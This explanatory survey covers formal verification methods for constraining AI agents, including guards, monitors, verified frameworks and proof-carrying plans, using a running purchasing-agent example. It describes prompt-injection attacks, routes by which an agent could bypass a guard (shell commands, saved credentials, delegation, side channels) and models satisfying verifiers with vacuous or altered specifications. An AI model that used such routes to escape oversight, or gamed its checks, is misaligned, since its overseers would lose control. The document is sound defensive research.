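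Rashie promises that firms will be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations", but also describes how an attacker could get around the system. If planted text makes Aristotle translate a restricted action as a permitted one, the kernel correctly accepts a proof about the wrong action. Rashie proposes a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, which should make such errors rarer but does not prove that the translation is correct.

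### Tracing where information came from

The purchasing agent might pay 40 units to an account number that it found in an unsolicited email. The payment is within the budget, so a guard that checks only the amount allows it. To catch it, the guard needs information about what influenced the call.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for rules of this kind. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to the later ones that it may have influenced. Policies are in Datalog, a language of simple logical rules that originated in database research. One of their rules is

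```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One rule denies any action that sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Other rules pass the labels "tainted" and "has secret" along the arrows, through chains of any length. Evaluation always finishes with a definite answer, because Datalog cannot express arbitrary programs.

FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation the language model used, so its graph treats each of the model's messages as dependent on everything in the model's history. The extra arrows lead to unnecessary refusals, but leaving out a needed arrow can let a forbidden action through. FORGE's guarantee, much like LeanGuard's, requires that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the recorded facts are accurate. Unlike Sankar and colleagues, Palumbo and colleagues count the monitor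 that evaluates the policies as part of their trusted base.

In a small test, an agent read a document containing a hidden instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a prompt warning against leaks, and in none with FORGE. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

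The results on τ²-bench were better than LeanGuard's. With three leading models, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. These gains show that a guard can help an agent with its task, perhaps because a refusal gives a capable model the chance to correct a mistake. The two studies used different models and rules, so comparing them does not show that Datalog is the better choice.

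Sankar and colleagues describe CaMeL, another defence against planted instructions, as keeping the agent's trusted control flow separate from untrusted data. A web page could then supply a price without determining whether the agent makes a payment. CaMeL also attaches capabilities, or permissions, that limit where information may go.

### Policies that a model writes

People wrote or reviewed LeanGuard's policies in advance. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model can set permissions for each user request. If someone asks the agent to buy paper, the model might allow the payment tool only for office suppliers and only up to a set price. These permissions can be much tighter than a general policy because the agent gets only the powers the task needs. The model can also update them after seeing the result of a tool call.

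Ordinary software enforces Progent's rules, but the rules now depend on a model that reads untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hostile tool result could lead the model to relax the rules. Progent uses separate prompts to decide whether an update is necessary and to write it, so an attacker has to defeat both, but neither is guaranteed to withstand an attack.

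Sankar and colleagues tested Progent on τ²-bench with a 27-billion-parameter model setting the permissions. Agents broke LeanGuard's rules in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% without any guard, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard, which scores zero violations by construction, and is weak evidence of how Progent performs with better models or human-written policies.

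AgentSpec gives developers a language for stating when a rule applies, what it checks and what the system should do about a violation. According to *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), VeriGuard uses an SMT solver to verify policies for individual actions.

### Checking the plan instead of the call

Wang and colleagues' own system, Lean4Agent, uses Lean before and after a run. It applies to agents that follow a written workflow, a graph of steps with instructions for the language model. Before the run, Lean checks that the steps fit together. For example, if the purchasing agent's workflow has a step that compares prices, an earlier step must have collected them. A language model also uses the instructions to write conditions that must hold before each step and conditions that should hold after it. Lean then checks that the earlier steps establish what each later step needs.

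The proof assumes that the language model can do every step, meaning that if a step's starting conditions hold, at least one possible execution by the model makes its final conditions true. This does not guarantee that the model will always produce such an execution. If a step in a verified workflow is to choose the cheapest offer within the budget, the agent may still choose a different one.

After the run, Lean4Agent looks for the step that went wrong. Lean and external programs check the precisely defined conditions, and a language model judges the rest. This can help developers improve the workflow, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

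Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the checks did an average of 11.94% better than those that failed, and using the diagnoses to revise workflows improved the programming results by a further 7.47%. The checks evidently find real defects in plans. But they do not restrict what an agent can do, so Lean4Agent would need a separate guard to enforce a spending limit.

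### Cedar and Amazon's agent policies

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has turned a guard of this kind into a commercial product. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a feature of its platform for running agents, became available in preview in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (AWS News, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks calls against rules written in Cedar and blocks everything by default. The reasoning it gives is close to that behind LeanGuard: language models do not reliably distinguish commands from data, so a secure design has to treat the model as untrusted.

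Cedar is older than the agent product. AWS introduced it in 2023, according to S&P Global (2026), and Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, says Cedar's Lean verification was released in April 2024. Rashie cites one of Cedar's theorems, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the engine evaluates them in. Like LeanGuard's soundness theorem, it holds for any policies a customer writes, so it doesn't guarantee that those policies are the right ones.

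AWS offers a separate tool for this, Cedar Analysis, which uses mathematical reasoning to find conflicts and redundant rules in a set of policies. Customers can also write rules in ordinary language, which AI translates into Cedar with automated checks. These tools could show the company that two of its spending rules contradict each other. To apply a limit of 100, the gateway would still need an accurate figure for past spending, including payments still in progress.

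Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, argues in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that a lack of trust often keeps companies from deploying agents. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, he and his colleague Shawn Bice explain that AgentCore's policy feature relies on Lean to prove the policy language correct. They add that they have not seen anyone else offer this type of guarantee. Sankar and colleagues have since proved a theorem of the same type about LeanGuard's evaluator. Leonardo de Moura, who leads Lean's development, also works for AWS, and in July 2026 Amazon made the largest donation in Lean FRO's history.

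De Moura told Computer Weekly that the user states a property and the proof guarantees that it always holds. In the same interview, Cook said that the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in the policy authorises an agent to do something its designers never intended. He said that formal verification eliminates this risk by proving that no such gap exists, but that is too strong, because the proof covers only the stated property. If the company proves that its agent never spends more than 100 but nobody thinks to exclude gift cards, the agent can still spend the whole budget on them.

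## Guarantees that do not depend on the model

LeanGuard's soundness theorem covers single verdicts, but the company with the purchasing agent wants to know that total spending stays within 100 over a whole run. A theorem about the whole run can hold for every language model, even one that an attacker controls, because its proof doesn't need to assume anything about how the model chooses its proposals. Developers can either prove once that the software around the model follows the policy whatever the model requests, or require a proof with every program or plan the model produces and run only those that have one.

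### A proof about every sequence of proposals

Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the payments that the agent proposes, which can be any integers. Write sₙ for the total spent after the guard has dealt with the first n proposals. Spending starts at s₀ = 0, and then

sₙ = sₙ₋₁ + aₙ if aₙ ≥ 0 and sₙ₋₁ + aₙ ≤ 100,

sₙ = sₙ₋₁ otherwise.

Induction shows that sₙ ≤ 100 for every n. At the start the total is 0. Suppose the total is at most 100 after n − 1 proposals. The guard allows the next payment only if the new total, sₙ₋₁ + aₙ, is at most 100. If the guard denies the payment, the total does not change. Either way the total is at most 100 after n proposals, so the bound holds for every n. For example, if the agent proposes 60, 70, 40 and 1, the totals are 60, 60, 100 and 100.

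The proof does not depend on where the proposals come from. It covers every sequence of integers a model could propose, whether the model picks them at random, copies them from a hostile web page or plans them for weeks.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can check this argument automatically. The agent and its guard could look like this:

```
method {:extern} Propose() returns (a: int)
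method {:extern} Pay(a: int)

method Run(n: nat) {
  var s := 0;
  for i := 0 to n
    invariant 0 <= s <= 100
  {
    var a := Propose();
    if 0 <= a && s + a <= 100 {
      Pay(a);
      s := s + a;
    }
  }
}
```

`Propose` stands for the language model. It has no body, so Dafny has to consider every integer it could return. Verification researchers call such an arbitrary value "havoc". The `invariant` line is the induction claim. Dafny proves that it holds before the first proposal and that each pass through the loop preserves it. If a programmer deleted the test `s + a <= 100`, Dafny would report an error.

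The invariant is about the variable s. It limits real spending only if `Pay` charges exactly a and the agent has no other way to pay.

### From one loop to a whole framework

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this method to an agent framework, the ordinary software that passes a model's requests to its tools. It also represents the model as a procedure without a body, which may return any value of a fixed type called Action. The type lists the kinds of action the framework offers, so it depends on the framework's design and not on the model's training or abilities.

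A real framework is too complicated for a direct proof like the one above, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of it. The abstract system is short and says only what matters for safety. The concrete system follows the framework's actual operation. In both, an action a in state s produces an event e and a new state s′. The event is what the framework does to the outside world, such as paying 40 units, or nothing if it rejects the action. The policy is a condition

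Π(s, a, e, s′)

that every step must satisfy.

For the purchasing agent, the abstract system could store a single number, the total spent. The concrete system might instead keep a ledger of payments and add them up whenever it needs the total. The two states match if the abstract number equals the sum of the whole ledger. The developers then have to prove that the concrete system refines the abstract one, which takes three conditions:

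1. The starting states match. Here the abstract total is 0 and the ledger is empty.
2. Whenever the states match and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, after which the states match again.
3. If the abstract step complies with the abstract policy, the concrete step complies with the concrete policy.

Suppose a programmer tries to save time by adding up only the latest ten ledger entries. After eleven payments of 9, the abstract total is 99 and the shortened sum is 90. The concrete system allows a twelfth payment of 9, since 90 + 9 is below 100, and real spending rises to 108. The abstract system denies the same payment, so it has no matching step. Condition 2 is therefore false, and Dafny will not accept a proof of it. Tests that used only short runs would have missed the bug.

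By the soundness theorem, if the abstract system complies with its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract system, then every step of the concrete system complies with the concrete policy, whatever model supplies the actions.

To prove this, take any model and any run of the concrete system, and feed the model's actions from that run to the abstract system. The two systems start in matching states (condition 1), and the abstract system can follow the concrete one step by step (condition 2). The abstract run complies because the abstract system does so for every sequence of actions, and therefore the concrete run complies too (condition 3). Dafny has checked the whole proof.

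The language model, its prompts and its training are therefore outside the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the policy, the definition of matching states, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the model's text into an action. That code can misread a payment without breaking the budget. If it reads a requested payment of 70 as 7, the agent buys the wrong thing but stays within budget, because the framework both checks and pays 7. The agent could exceed the budget if the framework checked the parsed amount but sent the model's original text to the bank.

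### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a minimalist framework in which an agent is a graph of steps. Each step outputs a label when it ends, and the framework follows the arrow with that label to the next step. The verified interface has four types of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and run for at most a set number of steps.

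The rule on tools checks which tool the agent calls. If the company approved a payment tool, this policy would not limit the amounts paid. To limit them, the company would have to add the budget rule and have the framework verified again.

Claude models wrote most of the formal material in a seven-phase pipeline, and Dafny checked the result. A model that has seen the framework's code may write a specification that merely repeats what the code does, including its bugs. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety conditions, a restriction they call the information barrier. For comparison, they also had the model write the conditions with access to the code.

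The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more than runs with it.

Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted ones. The guarantee covers only this generated program, so a company still running PocketFlow's original code would not have it. The theorem also does not cover timing or actions that run at the same time, which matters for a budget, as the two simultaneous payments of 40 showed.

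PocketFlow is small by design. Moon and Varshney say that the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens of action types.

### A condition that was true of nothing

Before the final proof attempt, each specification had to pass three checks. First, Dafny had to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds. Second, Dafny had to reject a version of the proof with most of its content removed, because a specification that such a proof could satisfy would require almost nothing. Third, Dafny had to reject a version of the proof in which a language model had inserted a plausible error.

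All the specifications passed all three gates, but one contained a safety condition that restricted nothing. It came from the document-lookup workflow, where the agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list. The template for safety conditions had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but no field for documents.

With the barrier in place, the model had to use the existing fields, so it recorded each opened document as a "tool call" and required the document to be on the approved list. This restriction was real, but its name was misleading. Without the barrier, the model had information showing that the workflow contained no such tool calls, so it left the approved list empty. The condition "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and it would have stayed true whichever documents the agent opened, including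 confidential ones.

The gates did not catch this because they tested other parts of the proof. Dafny correctly rejected the proof when content was removed or an error was planted in those parts, but neither change touched the empty list. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each safety condition refers to something that can occur. The purchasing agent would have the same problem if the proof showed that all entries under "transfers" stay within the budget, but the system filed every payment under "purchases".

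The case also complicates the argument for the barrier. Moon and Varshney introduced it to stop specifications from copying the code, but no specification written without it copied the code in a way that made it worthless. At least in this workflow, the barrier instead prevented a model from skipping a condition that did not seem to apply.

### Complete mediation

A proof about a guard or framework limits an agent only if every effect the agent can cause passes through that guard or framework. This condition is called complete mediation, and Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity. In the symbols used earlier, the proof establishes M ⊆ S for runs in which the framework handles every payment. If the agent can pay another way, the real system has runs outside M, and the theorem does not apply to them.

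The purchasing agent could exceed its budget in several ordinary ways. It might have a browser with the company's card saved in it, or be able to read a file with the password for the bank's interface. It might ask a second agent, with its own budget, to place the order. None of this requires breaking into anything, and the guard's record would still show 60 units spent.

The usual remedy is to keep the means of acting away from the agent. If only the guard holds the bank password, the agent cannot pay without going through the guard, even if it discovers the bank's address. The company then has to examine every remaining tool for side effects, including tools that seem harmless. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can place an order if some shop accepts orders through a link.

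Some programming languages make mediation easier to establish. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) assume that generated programs can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of functions, such as those that open or write files. They note that this is relatively easy to enforce in Dafny, or in any language where only the standard library can reach the operating system. A verifier then only has to examine the calls to those functions.

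*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) likewise treats the language model as an adversary that can act only through tool calls, and assumes that the surrounding software can intercept every call. Metere claims that this is true of all software supporting a common format for agent skills. That looks too broad, since a model provider's own servers sometimes run a web search before the developer's program sees the request.

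Skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent, raise a further difficulty because they often include scripts that the agent can run. When a guard intercepts a request to run a script, the request contains the script's name but not what the script will do. Metere therefore analyses the scripts in advance. His method computes a set of effects that is certain to include everything a script can do, and possibly more, then checks that the skill has declared all of them.

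Metere uses a solver to search for violations in sequences of tool calls up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities, each call can use one of the ten or something undeclared, so eight calls allow 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. That number is manageable, but the search does not cover a ninth call. The induction on the purchasing agent's budget covers runs of any length.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action that any model could choose. But effect exclusivity is an assumption about the deployed software, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the framework if one exists. Even verified programs run on unverified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the Lean runtime beneath a verified compression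 library. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox for this reason.

### Why a shell empties the guarantee

Many agents, especially those that write software, have a tool that runs any command on the command line, or shell. Suppose the company adds such a tool to the purchasing agent's framework. The new action takes one argument, the text of the command, and produces the event "ran a command".

The proof is still valid. Every payment the agent requests through the payment tool stays within the budget, and the policy allows every command. But one command could contact the bank directly and pay 70 units. Another could edit the file where the guard keeps its record, changing 60 to 0. To exclude these commands, the policy would have to determine what an arbitrary command does, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general. Moon and Varshney write that such an action "collapses the guarantee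 onto the primitive", meaning that the system is only as safe as the shell.

Removing the shell may not be enough if the agent can still write programs. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) points out that a program with loops and permission to start other programs can easily recreate tool use. The choice of action types therefore largely determines how much the guarantee is worth. An agent that can only search a catalogue, request a payment and send a fixed form is easy to restrict, but it cannot do other work, such as repairing the company's website.

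### Programs that arrive with proofs

The other approach lets the model write programs but requires it to prove that they are safe. It goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997 for running programs from untrusted sources. The user's computer derives a formula from the program, called a verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the user's safety policy. The proof attached to the program must establish that formula.

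The user's computer derives the formula from the program it received, so an attacker gains nothing by supplying a proof about a different program. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof will normally fail the check. In the rare case where it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Suppose the purchasing agent writes a program that asks three shops for the price of a printer and pays the lowest price p. The policy attaches the condition s + p ≤ 100 to the payment. Nobody knows p when the computer checks the program, so the formula has to hold for every price:

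for all s and p, s + p ≤ 100.

This is false, and no proof exists. If the agent adds a test, so that the program pays only when p ≥ 0 and s + p ≤ 100, the formula becomes

for all s and p, if p ≥ 0 and s + p ≤ 100, then s + p ≤ 100.

Now the proof is trivial. It covers every price the shops might quote, including one that a hostile shop chooses after the check.

Kamran and colleagues built a version for code that language models write. The user picks safety properties from a list, and the system attaches matching conditions to functions that handle files. In a case study, they asked GPT-4 to write a function that adds a file name to the path of a user's documents folder. Its Python version accepted a name such as "../../etc/passwd", which leads out of the folder to a sensitive file. In Dafny, with the conditions in place, GPT-4 produced a verified function on its first attempt, using about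 3,350 tokens.

Kamran and colleagues tried only this one task and attached the conditions by hand. GPT-4 also satisfied the verifier by adding its own requirements that nobody call the function with a dangerous file name. This is legitimate, but the program that calls the function must then ensure that the file name is safe. A model could also satisfy the verifier by adding requirements that contradict each other, because nobody could then call the function and any claim about it would be easy to prove. Kamran and colleagues checked that this had not happened.

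### Formal confinement

In 2025, Forall LLC, a small contractor that works on AI security, built a prototype called formal confinement, in which an AI system may deliver a program only together with a Lean proof. The programs are in Imp, a tiny language that teachers use to explain how programs work. The user writes a precondition P, which describes the situation before the program runs, and a postcondition Q, which must hold afterwards. The AI system has to supply a program c and a proof of

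{P} c {Q},

which means that if P holds and c runs to its end, Q holds. Computer scientists call this a Hoare triple.

Proofs of Hoare triples follow the structure of the program. To show that Q holds after the assignment s := s + a, it is enough to show that Q holds beforehand with s + a in place of s. If Q is s ≤ 100, the claim to prove is s + a ≤ 100. If the program makes the assignment only after testing that s + a ≤ 100, the claim holds in that branch. In the other branch s does not change, so P must already guarantee s ≤ 100. For a loop, the AI system has to find an invariant, as in the Dafny example.

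The prototype measures the "verification burden", the ratio of tokens used to prove a program correct to tokens used to write it. The burden ranged from 1.5 to 4.2 in this setting, so a program that took 1,000 tokens to write needed another 1,500 to 4,200 to prove correct.

Those figures are from an early experiment. The method did not work well with the models of the time, according to notes from a talk about it at the *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025). On VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model in the first half of 2025 wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but produced only 3.6% of the proofs, with one attempt at each. Agents have since verified much of Signal's protocol, so weak proving ability is a far smaller obstacle now.

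Imp's simplicity is a more lasting limitation. In 1973, Butler Lampson described the problem of confining a program. He required, among other things, that a confined program call only other confined programs and that its controller determine all its inputs. Imp programs meet such rules almost automatically because they can only calculate with variables. They cannot open a file or contact a bank, so an agent confined in this way can return a sorting procedure but cannot buy a printer.

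*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay from the same project, says that specifications are workable for pure functions, which only turn inputs into outputs, but that proofs about programs with outside effects are a distant prospect. It adds that an arbitrarily powerful AI system could probably still escape through side channels, such as the time a program takes to run. The approach relies on AI systems becoming very good at writing proofs well before they become that dangerous. In the period between, confinement would be useful as one of several layers of defence.

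### Outputs that carry proofs

An AI system can also attach a proof to a single answer. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call this proof-carrying output. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. An answer y to the signed input x complies exactly when

φ(x, y) = 1.

For the purchasing agent, x could contain the signed budget and the record of past payments, y could be the proposed payment, and φ could be the test s + a ≤ L. The user checks the proof before acting on the answer. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving car behavior and the transparency of recommendations, using the proof assistant Rocq and logics for events over time.

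As with the Lean-Agent Protocol, the proof adds little for a rule this simple. The main contribution of Avni and colleagues is the record. Before acting, the user makes a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, and stores it in a ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment hides its contents until an audit and prevents the user from changing them in the meantime.

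If the purchasing agent made a disputed payment, the company could not later replace the rule with a more lenient one or claim to have checked a different proof. This makes the company accountable, but the payment could still be wrong. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave out whether the inputs are authentic and whether the rule is correct. They also exclude free prose, so the agent could not attach a useful proof to a letter apologising for a late refund.

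### Checking a plan before it starts

Formal confinement handles programs without outside effects, but a purchasing agent must have them to be useful. The programming language designer Erik Meijer proposes combining confinement with outside effects by having the agent only write a plan. A checker compares the plan with the rules, and a separate program carries it out if it is approved.

Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes an assistant that can read and send email. A user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to an outsider. An ordinary agent may obey that instruction. Under Meijer's proposal, the agent writes its plan before reading any mail. The plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the summary. Because the plan is fixed before the agent reads the hostile message, the message cannot add a step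 that sends mail.

It can still corrupt the text of the summary. The plan may also be bad from the start, for instance if the attacker hid the instruction in the description of the email tool. The checker can catch such plans by tracing data through them before anything runs. For example, it could enforce a rule that forbids any path from the contents of the inbox to a message sent to an external address.

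The rules must be written carefully. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans to delete every file ending in ".txt". This plan satisfies a rule that requires only that the two files be gone afterwards. Meijer adds a frame condition to the deletion tool, stating that it leaves files that don't match the given pattern unchanged, and writes that the plan then fails. As printed, however, the condition describes only the tool, and the rule for the plan still requires only that the two files be gone. The rule also has to state that every other file survives.

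In a later talk, Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, uses the case of a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell him a car for one dollar. The dealer writes its prices and lowest acceptable offers as logical rules, and the agent's plan takes the same form. Let D be the set of deals that the plan could make and B the set that the business rules allow. The check is whether

D ⊆ B.

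An SMT solver searches for a deal that is in D but not in B. It finds one, a sale at one dollar, so the dealer's system rejects the plan and asks the agent for another. Meijer treats agents as guilty until proven innocent because a harmful action harms society more than a refused one, and a new plan takes almost no effort to produce.

This version departs a little from proof-carrying code. Meijer says the model should do the hard work of proving and leave only the easy checking to others, but here the solver looks for the counterexample itself. The model therefore doesn't have to produce a proof, but the solver becomes part of the trusted base. His system also translates the user's request into a formal specification automatically, and an error in that translation could let a wrong plan through. Meijer calls the approach "watertight", which is fair only if the rules used to check the plans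 are correct.

A plan's later actions can depend on the results of earlier ones. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), based on another of Meijer's talks, shows a small Lean example in which a plan can read a file, delete a file or finish, and the steps after a read may depend on the file's contents. To prove that a plan deletes nothing, the agent has to show this for every text the file might contain. The program that carries out plans accepts only those with such a proof, so it rejects any plan with a deletion in any branch. The proof does not stop a plan from reading files it should leave alone, and it would be worthless if the program deleted a file whenever the plan called for reading one.

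### How the designs compare

| Design | Who writes the proof | When the check happens | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified framework | The framework's developers, possibly with AI | Once, and again after each change to the framework or policy | Choose each step after seeing the last result, from a fixed list of action types |
| Proof-carrying code and formal confinement | The AI system that writes the program | Before each program runs | Run any program in the language that it can prove safe |
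| Proof-carrying output | The AI system that gives the answer | Before the user acts on each answer | Give any answer covered by a formal rule |
| Meijer's plans | An SMT solver or the model | Before each plan starts | Carry out any approved plan, with the branches it foresaw |

A verified framework suits an agent that does the same kind of work many times. Proving the framework correct may take a lot of work, but the model never has to write a proof, and even a weak model gets the full guarantee. If each program needs its own proof, the work grows with the number of programs. At the proof overheads measured in 2025, the tokens used for one PocketFlow run would have been enough to prove between 400 and 2,300 programs of 1,000 tokens each. The comparison is crude, since the two experiments used different models and languages, but it suggests that proving individual programs is practical when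 an agent writes few of them or when a mistake would be serious.

Checking a whole plan can prevent an agent from buying only part of what it needs, which no guard on single calls can do. Suppose the agent wants a printer for 60 and cartridges for 70, which together exceed the company's budget, and the printer is useless without the cartridges. A guard allows the first payment and denies the second, so the company stays within its budget but has a printer it cannot use. A checker that sees both payments in the plan can reject it before the agent buys anything.

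In return, the agent has to decide in advance how it will respond to what it finds. If a shop offers a refurbished printer with cartridges included, and the plan has no branch for that, the agent must stop and write a new plan. By then it has read the shop's page, so hostile text there can influence the new plan, although the checker still applies the same rules. Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's success, though he expects it to help models reason.

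Meijer also expects some checks to happen during the run, because a checker cannot settle everything in advance. For example, a plan to spend 40 is safe if the agent has spent 60 when the checker approves it, but an employee might use the same budget before the plan reaches its payment. Running approved plans inside a verified framework solves this, because the framework compares the payment with the current total just before paying.

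## Whether the formal rule says what was meant

A proof can show that an agent obeys a formal rule regardless of which model it uses, but not that the rule is the one the company wanted. If a company wants its purchasing agent not to overspend, a person or a language model has to translate that wish into symbols, and the prover works only with those symbols.

### Four faults in a budget rule

Suppose total payments are meant to stay within 100, but the formal rule limits only each payment to 100. The rule then allows a payment of 60 followed by one of 50, for a total of 110. A proof that the guard enforces this rule would still be valid.

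A rule is vacuous if every system satisfies it. Suppose the company wants the guard to deny payments below 0 or above 100, and somebody writes "deny every payment with a < 0 and a > 100", where a is the amount. No number is both below 0 and above 100, so a guard that allows every payment satisfies the rule.

The rule that total payments never exceed 100 is better but incomplete. The agent sends refunds to customers, and if refunds go through a separate tool, the agent could refund 1,000 without breaking the rule. It could also subscribe to a service for 10 a month. The guard would count a single payment of 10, but the seller would charge the card 120 over the year.

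Finally, the guard may apply a correct rule to false facts. If the record shows 20 when the agent has spent 60, the guard computes 20 + 70 = 90 and allows a payment that brings the real total to 130. The company has to compare its records with the bank's, since rewriting the rule would not help.

Rules can also be too strict. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu et al., 2024) calls a specification too weak if it allows even one program that misbehaves, and too strong if it excludes behaviour the developer wants. People tend to notice a rule that is too strong, because the proof fails or the agent cannot do its job. A rule that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to it.

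### A blank that the solver fills in

Some of the Lean challenges that Comparator judges leave a definition blank for the solver to supply. Reservoir gives this example:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and ↔ means that two statements are equivalent. The solver is supposed to replace the first `sorry` with True or False and then prove the theorem, which would settle the Riemann hypothesis. But the solver can also write

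```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and the proof takes one step. The solution passes all of Comparator's checks, because Comparator checks little more about the blank than its name and type. Reservoir's instructions therefore require an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every challenge of this kind.

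For a yes-or-no question, the additional verifier could be a program that accepts only the literal word True or False. Checking other blanks takes judgement. Suppose the company asks an AI system to define which payments are "acceptable" and to prove that the guard allows only acceptable ones. The system could define an acceptable payment as one that the guard allows. The theorem would then be true of every guard, including one that allows every payment.

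### The verified compression program

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved that it works. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports that the conversion took about a week and has 32,000 lines of proof. One of the main theorems is that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or 1 gibibyte. The requirement in plain English was that decompressing compressed data returns the original. It does not mention the size limit, so somebody who read only the English would expect the theorem to cover a file of 2 gibibytes.

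A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies the equation, as long as the decompressor does the same. The equation does not restrict what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor did not produce, such as one made by an attacker.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip by an agent running Claude. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two faults in places that the proofs did not cover.

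One flaw was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had written a theorem. An archive's header gives the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. This is a denial-of-service flaw, because an attacker can use it to stop the program from serving anyone else. The ordinary unzip program does check the size. A specification that limited memory use to the size of the file would have exposed the mistake, because nobody could have proved that the code met it.

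The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, computing the sum in 64 bits. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, as the eight-bit total did in the purchasing agent's guard. The program could then read far more data into memory than the runtime had reserved. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. A better specification of lean-zip would not have caught it, because every proof about a running Lean program assumes the runtime works.

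### Translating English into formal rules

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into a formal statement. Checking that the result compiles is easy, but it shows only that the statement is well formed. "Each payment is at most 100" compiles even though the company wanted a different rule.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the difference on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models in the table, but using it alone made little difference to the earlier results.

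| Translator | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with Lean and search tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

A model can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. Giving GPT-5.2 only Lean's error messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, but the number that were also faithful rose only from 45 to 127.

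One of the agent's Lean translations is false because Mathlib defines matrix inverses differently from the textbook. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean statement looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. One of the two AI judges gave the translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

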